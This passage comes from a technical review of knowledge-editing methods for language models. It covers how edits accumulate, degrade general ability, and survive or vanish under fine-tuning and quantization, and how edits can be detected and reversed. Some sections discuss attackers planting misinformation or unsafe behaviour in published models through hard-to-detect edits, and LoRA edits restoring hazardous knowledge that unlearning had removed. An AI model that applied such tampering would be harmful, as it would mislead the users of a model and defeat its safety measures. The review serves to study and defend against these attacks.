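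Their main text puts the number of dimensions AlphaEdit protects below 20 out of more than 10,000, but a table in the appendix implies between 10 and 43, depending on the layer. The appendix is also unclear about which matrix the table describes. The table could mean that AlphaEdit protects only 10 to 43 directions and can change the rest, or that it can change only 10 to 43 and has almost no room to store edits. The first reading is more likely, which would mean AlphaEdit probably protects too little. Its high scores after 2,000 edits rule out the second, because an update confined to 43 input directions can set the outputs for at most 43 independent keys.

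A single edit can also damage the model much more widely. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which one editing pass changed less than 1% of LLaMA-1's parameters and reduced its accuracy on unrelated tasks to near zero.

ROME's formula shows how one edit could do this. It divides by

$$q = k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$$

which measures how distinctive the subject's key is. If $C$ is the average of $kk^T$ over sampled text, the root-mean-square share of the edit that this text receives is $1/\sqrt{q}$. For a key of average distinctiveness in a space with 10,000 dimensions, that is the 1% calculated earlier. But if $q$ were 1, the share would be 100%, and an edit about one subject would hit ordinary text as hard as the subject itself. A model could hardly survive that.

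The quantity $q$ is always positive when the same key appears on both sides of the product. If software combined two versions of the key, such as one averaged over random prefixes and one from the bare prompt, the product could come close to zero and the update would become very large. Using one version throughout removes this risk. Checking $q$ and the size of the weight change before accepting an edit takes little compute and requires no test prompts.

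### Uncertainty after edits that score well

An edit can pass the usual tests and still cause errors in the text the model goes on to write. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an edit makes a model say that the basketball player Klay Thompson has changed teams. When asked whether Thompson's teammate Steph Curry has also changed teams, the edited model writes that Curry won championships with the Golden State Warriors and, in 2019, with the Toronto Raptors. Before the edit, it correctly said that Curry had played only for the Warriors. The edit scored 100% on both efficacy and specificity. Gu and colleagues explain that such tests typically check the first generated token, which can be right even if the rest is wrong.

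To find such problems, they measure how much a model's answers vary:

1. They write six paraphrases of a question and sample five answers to each.
2. They turn every answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. They measure how far apart the answers to the same paraphrase are, and how far the average answer moves from one paraphrase to another.
4. They average the two measures to get the uncertainty $U$, and calculate its relative growth after the edit:

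$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{post}} - U_{\text{pre}}}{U_{\text{pre}}}$$

The table shows the growth for Llama-3-8B after single edits from three datasets (percent):

| Editor | zsRE | Wikirecent | Wikicounterfact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44 | 58 | 47 |
| MEMIT | 42 | 55 | 50 |
| AlphaEdit | 31 | 49 | 24 |
| MEND | 38 | 56 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning | 57 | 84 | 26 |
| IKE | 40 | 79 | 16 |

Uncertainty grew for every editor and dataset, even with IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged. On two of the three datasets, it grew more with IKE than with AlphaEdit. Gu and colleagues take the growth as a sign of damage from changing the weights, but some of it must come from the conflict between a new answer and what the model learned in training, which any method of updating the model would cause. Uncertainty was also measured on rewordings of the edited question, so it is better evidence about whether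 the edit is stable than about damage elsewhere.

In a small comparison with human judgment, two annotators graded answers to 20 edited questions and to related questions from 0 to 5, where 5 means essentially correct. After AlphaEdit, grades on one group of related questions fell from 3.60 to 2.90, although the edits scored 96.2% on specificity. After MEMIT, they fell from 3.70 to 2.75. This supports the claim that specificity scores do not reflect all of the damage.

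These results don't show that $\Delta U$, the change in uncertainty, measures how much grades fall. Averaged over the three groups of questions, grades fell more for MEMIT (0.68) than for ROME (0.60), but uncertainty grew more for ROME. The grades before editing are also much lower for ROME than for the other two editors, which is odd because all three should have started from the same model.

### How edits build up

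Most tests of single edits restore the original weights before making the next edit. In use, the edits stay. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, write this as

$$M_t = E(M_{t-1}, S_t)$$

where $E$ is the editor, $S_t$ is the fact or batch of facts for step $t$, and $M_{t-1}$ is the model that all the previous steps have left behind. With an editor like MEMIT, each step works as follows:

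1. The editor runs the new prompts through the altered model. Earlier edits to the lower layers have shifted the hidden states, so the keys in the higher layers are no longer quite what they would have been in the original model.
2. Gradient descent looks for a hidden state that produces the new answer. The editor limits the change to a multiple of the current state's length, so if states have grown longer, it can make larger changes.
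3. The editor solves for the weight changes and adds them to the matrices.
4. Those changes also add a small share of the new residuals to the outputs for every other key, including the keys of earlier edits. The next step starts from this model.

The second step can create a feedback loop. Vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, so adding one to another nearly always makes it longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every edit adds to an unrelated hidden state a vector 1% as long as the state is at that point. After 10,000 edits, the state is 1.65 times its original length. At 2%, it is 7.4 times its original length. If the added vectors had stayed at 2% of the original length, the state would be only 2.2 times as long as it was originally, so most of the growth in the 2% case comes from the feedback.

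Gu and colleagues measured the length of the vectors that gradient descent finds for each edit. With MEMIT, the average length was about 23 for isolated edits. As edits accumulated, the vectors grew far longer than 64, the typical length of an activation in a healthy model. Lowering the limit on vector length from 4 times the activation's current length to 0.75 times slowed the growth but did not stop it with MEMIT, ROME or AlphaEdit.

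Growing vectors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they grew most steadily with ROME, which fails sooner than the other two. ROME edits only one layer, so its earlier edits don't shift the keys that enter that layer. But it doesn't protect those edits, because its matrix $C$ represents Wikipedia text and doesn't include the facts ROME has installed.

This is how later edits overwrite earlier ones. If each later edit adds 1% of a residual to the output for Darrieux's key, and the residuals point in unrelated directions, 1,000 edits add up to about 32% of a residual and 10,000 to about 100%, which is as large as the edit that made her mother tongue English. The total grows much faster if the residuals point in similar directions. Each edit's share is also probably higher than 1%, the typical figure for running text, because edited keys all come from the ends of names and probably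 overlap more.

The update formulas for AlphaEdit and the sequential form of MEMIT include the keys of earlier edits, $K_p$, and keep the outputs for those keys as stable as possible. But the editor records each key when it makes the edit. Once later edits have changed the lower layers, Darrieux's name produces a somewhat different key in the higher layers, while the formula still stabilizes the output for the old key.

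### General ability after many edits

Li and colleagues tested whether edits affect performance on tasks unrelated to the edited facts. They made edits one at a time with seven editing methods, on models including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and then ran standard benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems).

With fewer than about 20 edits, most of the editors left the models' scores intact, but one called KN ruined Llama-2-7B in fewer than ten. ROME did a lot of damage after more than 20 edits, while PMET, a relative of MEMIT, did little even after hundreds. The paper contradicts itself about MEND, listing it both among the editors that preserve ability and among those that don't. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the "muting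 effect".

Models further trained to follow instructions declined more slowly. In tests of models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models declined less under ROME, but size made no clear difference with MEMIT.

Li and colleagues also conclude that even dozens of edits weaken a model's safety. They tested this with TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ToxiGen, which they used to check whether it can tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Neither measures whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Scores also rose for many editing methods at 100 edits, which they suspect happened because the model's knowledge was so badly disrupted. If they are right, these scores are poor evidence that edits make a model either more or less safe.

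These results describe the editors of 2024. Suresh and Hariharan tested AlphaEdit for longer in their 2026 reproduction, making up to 10,000 edits on four models. Their CounterFact results were as follows (percent):

| Model | Measure | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Efficacy | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Specificity | 89.5 | 69.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
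| Llama-3.2-3B | Efficacy | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Specificity | 87.1 | 66.5 | 46.7 | 44.9 |
| GPT2-XL | Efficacy | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT2-XL | Specificity | 78.1 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J | Efficacy | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-J | Specificity | 83.4 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 62.2 |

Under the loose rule, which these scores use, a model that had lost all information about the facts would score about 50% by chance on both efficacy and specificity. At 5,000 edits, all four models score close to 50% on both, so their answers to these prompts were probably no better than random. An efficacy of 49% therefore doesn't show that half the edits survived.

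In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu and colleagues report a case where a loose scoring rule missed most of the damage from editing. After 1,000 ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, efficacy was still 75.1% on CounterFact, but it was 1.5% on zsRE, which scores answers more strictly. Specificity on zsRE had fallen from 32.0% to 0.2%.

GPT-J's recovery in the reproduction is hard to believe, because another 5,000 edits should not repair a model that the first 5,000 wrecked. Its scores on GLUE and similar tasks also declined gradually, with no collapse at any point. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. If it is an artifact, the results at 5,000 edits may be wrong.

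The decline of Llama-3-8B is more credible because it also appears on other benchmarks. Over 10,000 edits, its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Guessing should score above 0.1 on yes-or-no questions, so the edited model may have stopped answering "yes" or "no" at all.

XSTest comes closer to measuring safety. It mixes dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B's score held steady for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply to the level of the three weaker models. Suresh and Hariharan describe this as an erosion of refusal behavior. But the combined score doesn't show whether the model had begun to comply with dangerous requests, refuse everything or write nonsense, which would cause very different problems for someone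 running it.

Suresh and Hariharan also found that models edited with AlphaEdit produced incoherent text, even where efficacy was near 99%. Part of the cause was a faulty text-generation function in the published code. Replacing it seemed to fix the output of unedited models, but the edited models still produced incoherent text, and the researchers could not determine whether the code or the editing was the cause. Ikram and colleagues found that most AlphaEdit edits worked in free generation, so the method does not inevitably lead to incoherence.

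AlphaEdit did well on some newer models and badly on others. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen2.5-3B reached 99.8% efficacy and lost only 4 points of specificity. Gemma-2-2B reached 45.3% efficacy, and its specificity fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that an extra normalization step after Gemma-2's MLPs rescales the edit in a way that AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for. Fang and colleagues had already measured a weaker efficacy of only 70.8% on another small model, phi-1.5.

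The failure on Phi-3 is less informative, because the tests probably did not score that model's answers properly. Even before editing, Phi-3 preferred the false answer on 46.4% of CounterFact prompts and got only 2.2% on zsRE.

AlphaEdit's 2,000 successful edits aren't directly comparable with the 20 or so that most editors managed in 2024, because the edits were applied differently. Li and colleagues changed the weights after every fact, while Suresh and Hariharan made edits in batches of 100, so their 2,000 edits took only 20 updates. AlphaEdit is still clearly better than MEMIT under the same batching, but someone who corrects facts one by one as errors come in can't assume the same capacity.

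### Protection fitted to Wikipedia

Editing methods usually rely on a sample of Wikipedia text to preserve the model's other behavior. When the model solves math problems or writes code, it may use activation directions that it seldom uses on such text, so these safeguards, like the edit itself, can fail under distribution shift.

Kwon and colleagues show that the choice of text enters the update at exactly one point. Suppose an editor looks for the smallest change that gives the new keys $K$ the required residuals $R$, measuring its size with one matrix $A$ for the inputs and another, $G$, for the outputs. The solution is

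$$\Delta W = R\,(K^T A^{-1} K)^{-1} K^T A^{-1}$$

$G$ no longer appears in the formula. With a single key and $A = C$, the formula gives ROME's update. MEMIT uses a softer version of the same idea, and AlphaEdit uses a stricter one. In both, the sampled text affects the update only through $C$, so no other term corrects the error if $C$ comes from the wrong text.

In the constructed example, $C$ had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key was (2, 1). Suppose math problems produce keys like (0.5, 3), which use the second direction far more than the sampled text does. Such a key receives 1.63 times the residual, more than the edited subject itself. If the sample had included enough math to raise the second entry of $C$ from 1 to 9, the math key would receive only 0.53. But protecting one kind of text can leave another more exposed. In this case, the share for the different subject, (2, 0),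 would rise from 0.50 to 0.90.

On real models, Kwon and colleagues first compared three sources of text for $C$. They used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is public, and made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT. HumanEval, in the last column, is a set of short programming tasks (scores in percent):

| Text used for $C$ | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, as usual | 52.7 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
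| Wikipedia part of Dolma | 55.0 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| OLMo-2's pretraining mixture | 55.2 | 48.5 | 23.8 |

Dolma is a large public collection of training text. The math results fit the explanation well, because most of the gain came from moving beyond Wikipedia. The coding results fit it poorly, because another version of Wikipedia brought nearly all of the improvement, and adding code and the rest of the mixture brought only 0.6 points more. Some difference in how the two Wikipedia samples were prepared also seems to matter.

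Developers rarely publish their training data, and later training on instructions and preferences also changes how a model uses its layers. Moir, the method that Kwon and colleagues propose, therefore has the model generate the sample itself, starting from one random token in the vocabulary, and calculates $C$ from the resulting keys. Starting from the usual beginning-of-text marker works less well, because models trained as assistants then tend to generate openings such as "Certainly!". Producing the sample takes about two hours per model, and the editing methods need no other change.

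The largest reported difference is for Qwen3-8B. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, the model scored 79.9% on GSM8K when the edits used a sample of text it had written, and 10.9% when they used a sample of Wikipedia. On MMLU and a test of everyday reasoning, it stayed near its original level with either sample. An evaluation that used only tests like these would have almost completely missed the loss of mathematical ability. CounterFact's specificity test would be no more likely to reveal it, because its prompts are about the same kind of fact as the edits.

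This unevenness conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that editing damages all abilities about equally. The results may differ because Li and colleagues mainly used Llama-2-7B, which was weak at math before editing, while Qwen3-8B had much more math ability to lose.

The 79.9% score is for edits made in one batch, but corrections in real use arrive over time. After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits in sequence, Qwen3-8B scored 56.6% on GSM8K when the method used the model's own text and 0.2% when it used Wikipedia. The model's own text was again clearly better, but the sequential edits did more harm than the batch, with only a quarter as many edits. Kwon and colleagues also note that these scores don't show whether a model has lost the ability to reason or can no longer lay out an answer in the expected form.

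On OLMo-2, self-generated text delayed the damage more than it prevented it. A combined score for six benchmarks fell from 0.91 after 1,000 edits to 0.16 after 5,000. The score is a harmonic mean, so a collapse on one benchmark pulls it down sharply, but the model had clearly lost at least one important ability. *Beyond Local Edits* instead penalizes changes to the model's predictions for noisy versions of the edited prompt. With AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, this raised CounterFact specificity from 77.2% to 80.0% but lowered the paraphrase score by 1.5 points.

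Text that a model generates from a random token also differs from the text its users send. Long documents, unusual programming languages and earlier turns of a conversation all pass through the edited matrices, and Moir protects them only to the extent that the model happens to generate similar text. Kwon and colleagues note that researchers usually can't get data on actual use. A company that runs its own model may well have this data, and could use one part to estimate $C$ and another to check what the edits have changed.

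## Edited models that are later changed or handed on

A company that edits a model will often change it again, for example by fine-tuning it for a new task or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. It may also publish the weights, and people who download them may not know about the edits. The fifth premise is that edits survive later changes. Users want honest corrections to last and harmful edits to disappear.

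### How a later change can undo an edit

Suppose an edit adds $\Delta$ to a matrix $W$, so that the matrix returns the value $v_*$ for Danielle Darrieux's key $k_*$. A later change adds $E$ to the same matrix. The output for her key is then

$$(W + \Delta + E)\,k_* = v_* + Ek_*$$

Whether the edit survives in this matrix depends on $Ek_*$, the effect on that one key, rather than on the overall size of $E$. If $Ek_*$ were exactly the negative of the residual $v_* - Wk_*$, it would cancel the edit and restore the old value, but this is unlikely by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. More often, the later change leaves the signal for "English" in place but adds a disturbance that may outweigh it. The model might then answer "French" again or give a third answer.

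Merging averages the weights of several models, which weakens an edit. An equal average of the edited model and an unedited copy keeps half of $\Delta$, so Darrieux's key receives half of the residual. In the constructed example, the new answer needed 0.7 of the residual, so the old answer would return. This prediction is for one matrix, and a whole network may respond differently.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a few allowed values. An edit can survive this even if it changes each weight by much less than a step, the gap between neighboring allowed values. Suppose a key has 10,000 entries, each 1 or −1, and an edit moves every weight by a tenth of a step in the direction that helps. After rounding, about nine-tenths of the weights are the same as they would have been without the edit, but the other 1,000 or so have moved by a full step,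 and together they shift the output by about 1,000 steps. The rounding errors largely cancel and typically add up to only about 29 steps. If the edit had moved each weight by only a five-hundredth of a step, it would shift the output by about 20 steps, and the rounding errors could cancel it. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step, which doubles the rounding errors but doesn't enlarge the edit.

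Fine-tuning can also break an edit without changing the edited matrix. Changes in earlier layers alter the key, and changes in later layers alter how the model uses the value.

### Fine-tuning after editing

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND and then fine-tuned them, mostly on eight sets of commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA and with DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

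Here is the efficacy on zsRE after 1,000 edits, before and after fine-tuning (percent):

| Model | Editor | Before | LoRA | DoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
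| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA or DoRA weakened the edits in every case reported. Full fine-tuning did almost no damage to the edits in GPT-J but removed most of those in Llama-2-7B. The efficacy of MEND's edits on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.2% to 63.4% after DoRA. Edits were usually more fragile when more of them were made. With MEMIT on GPT-J, for example, efficacy after LoRA was 88.8% for 100 edits and 66.5% for 10,000.

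These drops may overstate how many whole answers the models lost. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, LoRA lowered efficacy from 89.8% to 50.0%, but Cheng and colleagues report that only 25.3% of the successful edits became unsuccessful. If the efficacy score counted each edit only as a success or a failure, a drop that large would mean that at least 44% of the successful edits had failed. The score therefore probably gives partial credit for answers with some correct tokens.

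On CounterFact, under the loose scoring rule, unedited Llama-2-7B preferred the new answer about 20% of the time. After AlphaEdit and full fine-tuning, it did so about 48% of the time, close to chance, so it had probably lost the edits without recovering its old preferences. GPT-2 XL's score fell to about 22%, its usual level before editing, which suggests that the old answers had returned. But its scores for 1,000 and 10,000 edits are identical to two decimal places, which may be a reporting error.

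Individual answers varied too. One edit replaced Paris with Philadelphia as the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Another edit was meant to give English as Darrieux's mother tongue, but the model answered "United States" until fine-tuning changed its answer to "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits had been suppressing "English" and that fine-tuning removed them. They also observe that answers that survive fine-tuning tend to be common words, while lost ones are often rarer, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. These patterns come from reading examples, so they are suggestive at most.

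### Why fine-tuning erases edits

Cheng and colleagues compared hidden states on 80 prompts, half about edited facts and half from the fine-tuning tasks. Fine-tuning moved the states further than editing did, in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit. This fits the idea that fine-tuning overwhelms edits rather than reversing them. In a smaller comparison, edits that later disappeared had moved the hidden states less than edits that survived.

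However, the prompts from the fine-tuning tasks probably make the overall difference look larger than it is. When Cheng and colleagues mapped GPT-J's states for the edit prompts alone, the fine-tuned and other models no longer formed separate groups. The large shift on everyday reasoning questions doesn't show that fine-tuning greatly changed how the model processes Darrieux's name.

They also suggest a reason for AlphaEdit's fragility. AlphaEdit writes into directions that ordinary text hardly uses, and they argue that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without any effect on its training error. But plain gradient descent changes a matrix by a sum of terms of the form

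$$E = \sum_t \delta_t k_t^T$$

where $k_t$ is the key for training token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the correction for its output. If no training key uses a direction $n$, then $k_t^Tn = 0$ for every token, so $En = 0$. Fine-tuning would leave the matrix's response to that direction unchanged.

Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA adds a product $BA$ to a matrix. $A$ usually starts with random values, so the change can affect inputs along directions that never occur in the training text. This might explain why LoRA damaged AlphaEdit's edits on GPT-J while full fine-tuning didn't, but not why full fine-tuning did the most damage on Llama-2-7B. The simple argument doesn't hold for common training methods, which rescale the change to each weight separately, and changes in other layers also matter.

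### Compression after editing

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested edits combined with two quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ, and two pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, which set a share of the weights to zero. They edited Llama-3-8B with fine-tuning, LoRA or MEMIT, in batches of 50 zsRE facts, and measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones.

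The table shows the overlap when they edited first and compressed afterward, along with the range of MMLU scores across the three editors (percent):

| Compression | Fine-tuning | LoRA | MEMIT | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 | 89 | 61 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 95 | 91 | 93 | 59 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 79 | 58 | 84 | 58–59 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 70 | 46 | 83 | 50–51 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 27 | 8 | 35 | 42–46 |
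| SparseGPT, 25% of weights | 96 | 86 | 87 | 60 |
| SparseGPT, 45% of weights | 64 | 36 | 62 | 52–53 |
| Wanda, 45% of weights | 65 | 37 | 75 | 49–52 |

Quantization to 8 bits did no visible harm, but at 4 bits the results depended heavily on the quantization method. GPTQ cut the score for LoRA edits from 100% to 58% while the MMLU score fell by only about 3 points, so a company that checked only general ability would miss most of the damage to the edits. MEMIT's edits usually withstood quantization best, perhaps because MEMIT makes larger changes for each fact, though the study didn't compare the sizes of the changes.

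The order of editing and compression also matters. Kolbeinsson and colleagues reversed it by compressing the model, editing it and then compressing it again with the same method. With AWQ at 3 bits, this raised the score for LoRA edits from 46% to 100% and for MEMIT edits from 83% to 92%. With GPTQ at 4 bits, it lowered the score for fine-tuning from 79% to 44%. No single order suits every combination of editing and compression methods, so it is safest to retest the edits in the compressed model that people will use.

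One of the study's most prominent order effects is less convincing. Editing with MEMIT and then pruning 25% of the weights with Wanda gave a score of 70%, while the reverse order gave 95%. But pruning 35% after MEMIT gave 85%, and pruning 45% gave 75%. Removing more weights should not protect the edits, so the result for 25% is probably a fluke. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the two orders gave 94% and 99%.

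### Detecting edits in a model with an unknown history

Someone who downloads a model may want to know whether an answer comes from training or from an edit. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, trained a classifier to tell the two apart. They made 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four editors: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, another learned editor. They kept only edits whose new answer was also the model's top choice on a paraphrase.

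The classifier used either the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question or the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. It needed little training data and continued to work on other models built from the same base model. A recipient who doesn't have a list of known edits can therefore make edits in a related model and train the classifier on those.

Edits made with ROME, and to a lesser extent with MEMIT, were easier to distinguish from unedited facts than those made with the two learned editors. One sign of an edit was that the model assigned the answer an unusually high probability. This is compatible with Hasegawa and colleagues' finding that edited models are underconfident, because a model can assign edited answers a higher probability than its other answers, but still a lower one than its accuracy on the edited facts would justify.

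The classifier judges one fact at a time, so the recipient still has to choose which facts to check. False alarms would be a problem in a broad search. Suppose someone edited 1,000 of a million facts and a detector was right 95% of the time for both edited and unedited facts. It would flag 950 edited facts and almost 50,000 unedited ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be right. Fine-tuning after the edit could also hide the signs the classifier relies on. Testing on related models doesn't settle this, because someone could edit those models after their fine-tuning rather than before it.

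### Reversing edits

A recipient who has the original weights can, in principle, easily reverse an edit. They can use the original model or subtract its weights from the edited ones to see what changed. Later fine-tuning makes the difference harder to interpret, because it then includes changes from both the edit and the fine-tuning.

Newer methods work without the original model. Like Xie and colleagues' work on attention heads, they use singular value decomposition to split an edited matrix into components $\sigma_i u_i v_i^T$. A large edit can appear among the components with the largest $\sigma_i$. Youssef and colleagues showed in 2026 that removing those components can remove edits and move the model's answers back toward the originals. But this method removes useful corrections along with harmful edits.

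In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove only chosen edits. Their method shrinks individual entries of $u_i$ and $v_i$ in the strongest components instead of deleting the components. It learns which entries to shrink by making the model's predictions for the chosen facts resemble those of a copy without these components. It also penalizes changes at tokens other than the last token of the subject's name, to limit the effect on other text.

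For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the method preserved 74% of the answers it was supposed to keep. Completely removing the strongest components preserved only 21%. Editing the chosen facts again preserved 85%, but a new edit needs a target answer, which the recipient may not know. Jiang and colleagues conclude that their method can separate edits when there are not too many of them. But losing about a quarter of the edits worth keeping would be a serious drawback for someone who wants to remove only a few bad ones.

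None of these methods requires the original model, but their other requirements differ:

| Task | Access to the edited model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an edit from hidden states | Hidden states, usually through the weights | A fact to check and examples of edits |
| Detect an edit from probabilities | Next-token probabilities | A fact to check and examples of edits |
| Remove all edits | Weights | The location of the edited matrices |
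| Remove selected edits | Weights | The location of the edited matrices and a list of facts |

Someone who can use a model only through a company's website can at best look for edits, because removing one requires the weights. Youssef and colleagues note that repeated sampling could in theory approximate the model's output probabilities. A recipient who reverses an edit can't fully check the result without the original model, because a plausible answer may still differ from the one the model gave before the edit.

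### Edits meant to remove knowledge

People also change models to remove information, such as private details or dangerous technical knowledge. A model that stops giving an answer may still contain the information. For example, reversal methods can recover something close to the original answers from the edited weights alone. These methods target edits that replace one fact with another, but relying on any small weight change to protect a secret is risky, because someone with the weights may be able to recover it.

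Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that later edits can also bring back knowledge that a model was trained to lose through unlearning. Llama-3-8B originally scored 58% on WMDP, a set of four-choice questions related to hazardous biology and cybersecurity. An unlearning method called gradient difference lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing would give. LoRA edits to unrelated zsRE facts then raised it to 54%. Using MEMIT or ordinary fine-tuning for the edits instead left it below 30%.

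The LoRA result is a clear warning, but it depends on the unlearning method. After unlearning with RMU, which disturbs the model's hidden states on the unwanted topics, the score stayed between 29% and 32% with all three editors. Gradient difference also gave erratic results elsewhere in the study, where compression to 8 bits, normally almost harmless, cut the unlearned model's MMLU score from 52% to 35%.

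A score that stays low doesn't prove that the information was deleted, because other prompts may retrieve it, as in Xie and colleagues' unlearning experiment. Multiple-choice scores measure whether the model chooses the right answer under one set of conditions, so they are weak evidence about what someone could recover with more effort or access.

### Whether fragility limits harmful edits

An attacker could edit false, biased or unsafe content into a model and then publish the model. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such edits, built from existing datasets. It has 5,936 items on misinformation, 800 on unsafe behavior and 127 on bias, and includes simple and multi-hop questions.

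On single-step questions, ROME had 99.1% edit success with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but portability was 58.4%. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were almost the same. An attacker's edits are therefore limited by the same weakness as honest ones, since the model often fails to use the inserted claim when answering related questions. An attacker who chooses the wording of the edit still can't control how users later ask about it.

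Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious edits largely preserve general abilities and are therefore hard to detect. Their specificity results make this less certain. With ROME on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specificity was only 41.7%, so more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same changed. Someone with the original model could notice this by comparing answers, but a recipient without it would find this harder. General benchmarks may not reveal the changes, just as they did not reveal most of the damage that 4-bit compression did to edits.

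Later changes don't reliably remove edits either, as the results for full fine-tuning of GPT-J and for 4-bit AWQ show. Those tests used ordinary facts and false ones from the standard datasets, so survival rates for harmful edits may differ. However, nothing in how the editing methods work makes a harmful answer easier to erase.

Partial survival also affects honest and malicious edits differently. Suppose each edit has a 50% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that all of a company's five corrections survive is about 3%, but the chance that at least one of an attacker's five harmful edits survives is about 97%. However, the company can test its model after every change and repeat the edits that failed, which an attacker usually can't do once someone else has the model.

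A recipient might fine-tune a model to erase unknown edits. Cheng and colleagues recommend fine-tuning only the edited layers, which they say removes more edits than fine-tuning every layer. For Llama-2-7B with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, they report that efficacy on CounterFact fell to 57.8% when they tuned only the edited layers and to 90.6% when they tuned all of them. But 90.6% is also their result for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, and their main table gives 56.9% for Llama-2-7B with DoRA. If 56.9% is the right figure, restricting the layers made almost no difference. The model also did worse on the new tasks when they tuned only the edited layers, averaging 65.4%, compared with 72.5% when they tuned only the other layers.

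## Whether other ways of updating a model hold up better

Most of the failures described so far come from locate-then-edit methods, and other ways of updating a model avoid some of them. A developer can store edits in an external memory, supply new facts in the prompt, fine-tune the model on all the edits together, or train it on thousands of documents written as if the new fact were true. The first three take fairly little compute, but each has a serious weakness under at least one of the shifts that make locate-then-edit methods fail. Training on documents works best when the model has to reason from the fact or defend it, but it takes much more compute per fact.

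| Method | New wording | Added context | Inference | Leakage | Many updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | Depends on the trigger | Can miss the edit | Weak | Low unless an edit misfires | Stored edits can collide |
| Facts in the prompt | Good | Fairly good | Good after training to reason | High if the wrong fact is attached | Depends on the search |
| Fine-tuning on all edits | Fairly good | Poor | Not tested | Not tested on neighboring facts | Good |
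| Synthetic documents | Good | Good, even against argument | Good for plausible facts | Not tested on neighboring facts | Expensive |

### When a stored edit applies

An external memory leaves the original weights unchanged, so a question that triggers no edit should get the same answer as before. GRACE applies an edit when the question's hidden state lies within the radius of the nearest stored key. SERAC uses a classifier to decide, and WISE has a router that sends each question either to the original parameters or to a separate set that holds the edits.

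Distance works as a trigger only if questions with the same meaning produce similar hidden states. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025) shows that shared words can affect this similarity more than shared meaning does. After an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the prompt "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" should trigger the edit and "The twin city of Portsmouth is" should not. But the Portsmouth prompt is often closer to the edited prompt. When it is, any radius large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the Portsmouth prompt, so the edit changes Portsmouth's twin city too.

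Rizwan and colleagues measured how common this is by comparing CounterFact edits, each with one paraphrase and one irrelevant prompt that shared many of the edit's words. In the second layer, the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was in 46% of cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7B and 10% for GPT-2 XL. These figures probably understate the problem for a large memory, where a paraphrase also has to be closer to its own key than to thousands of others.

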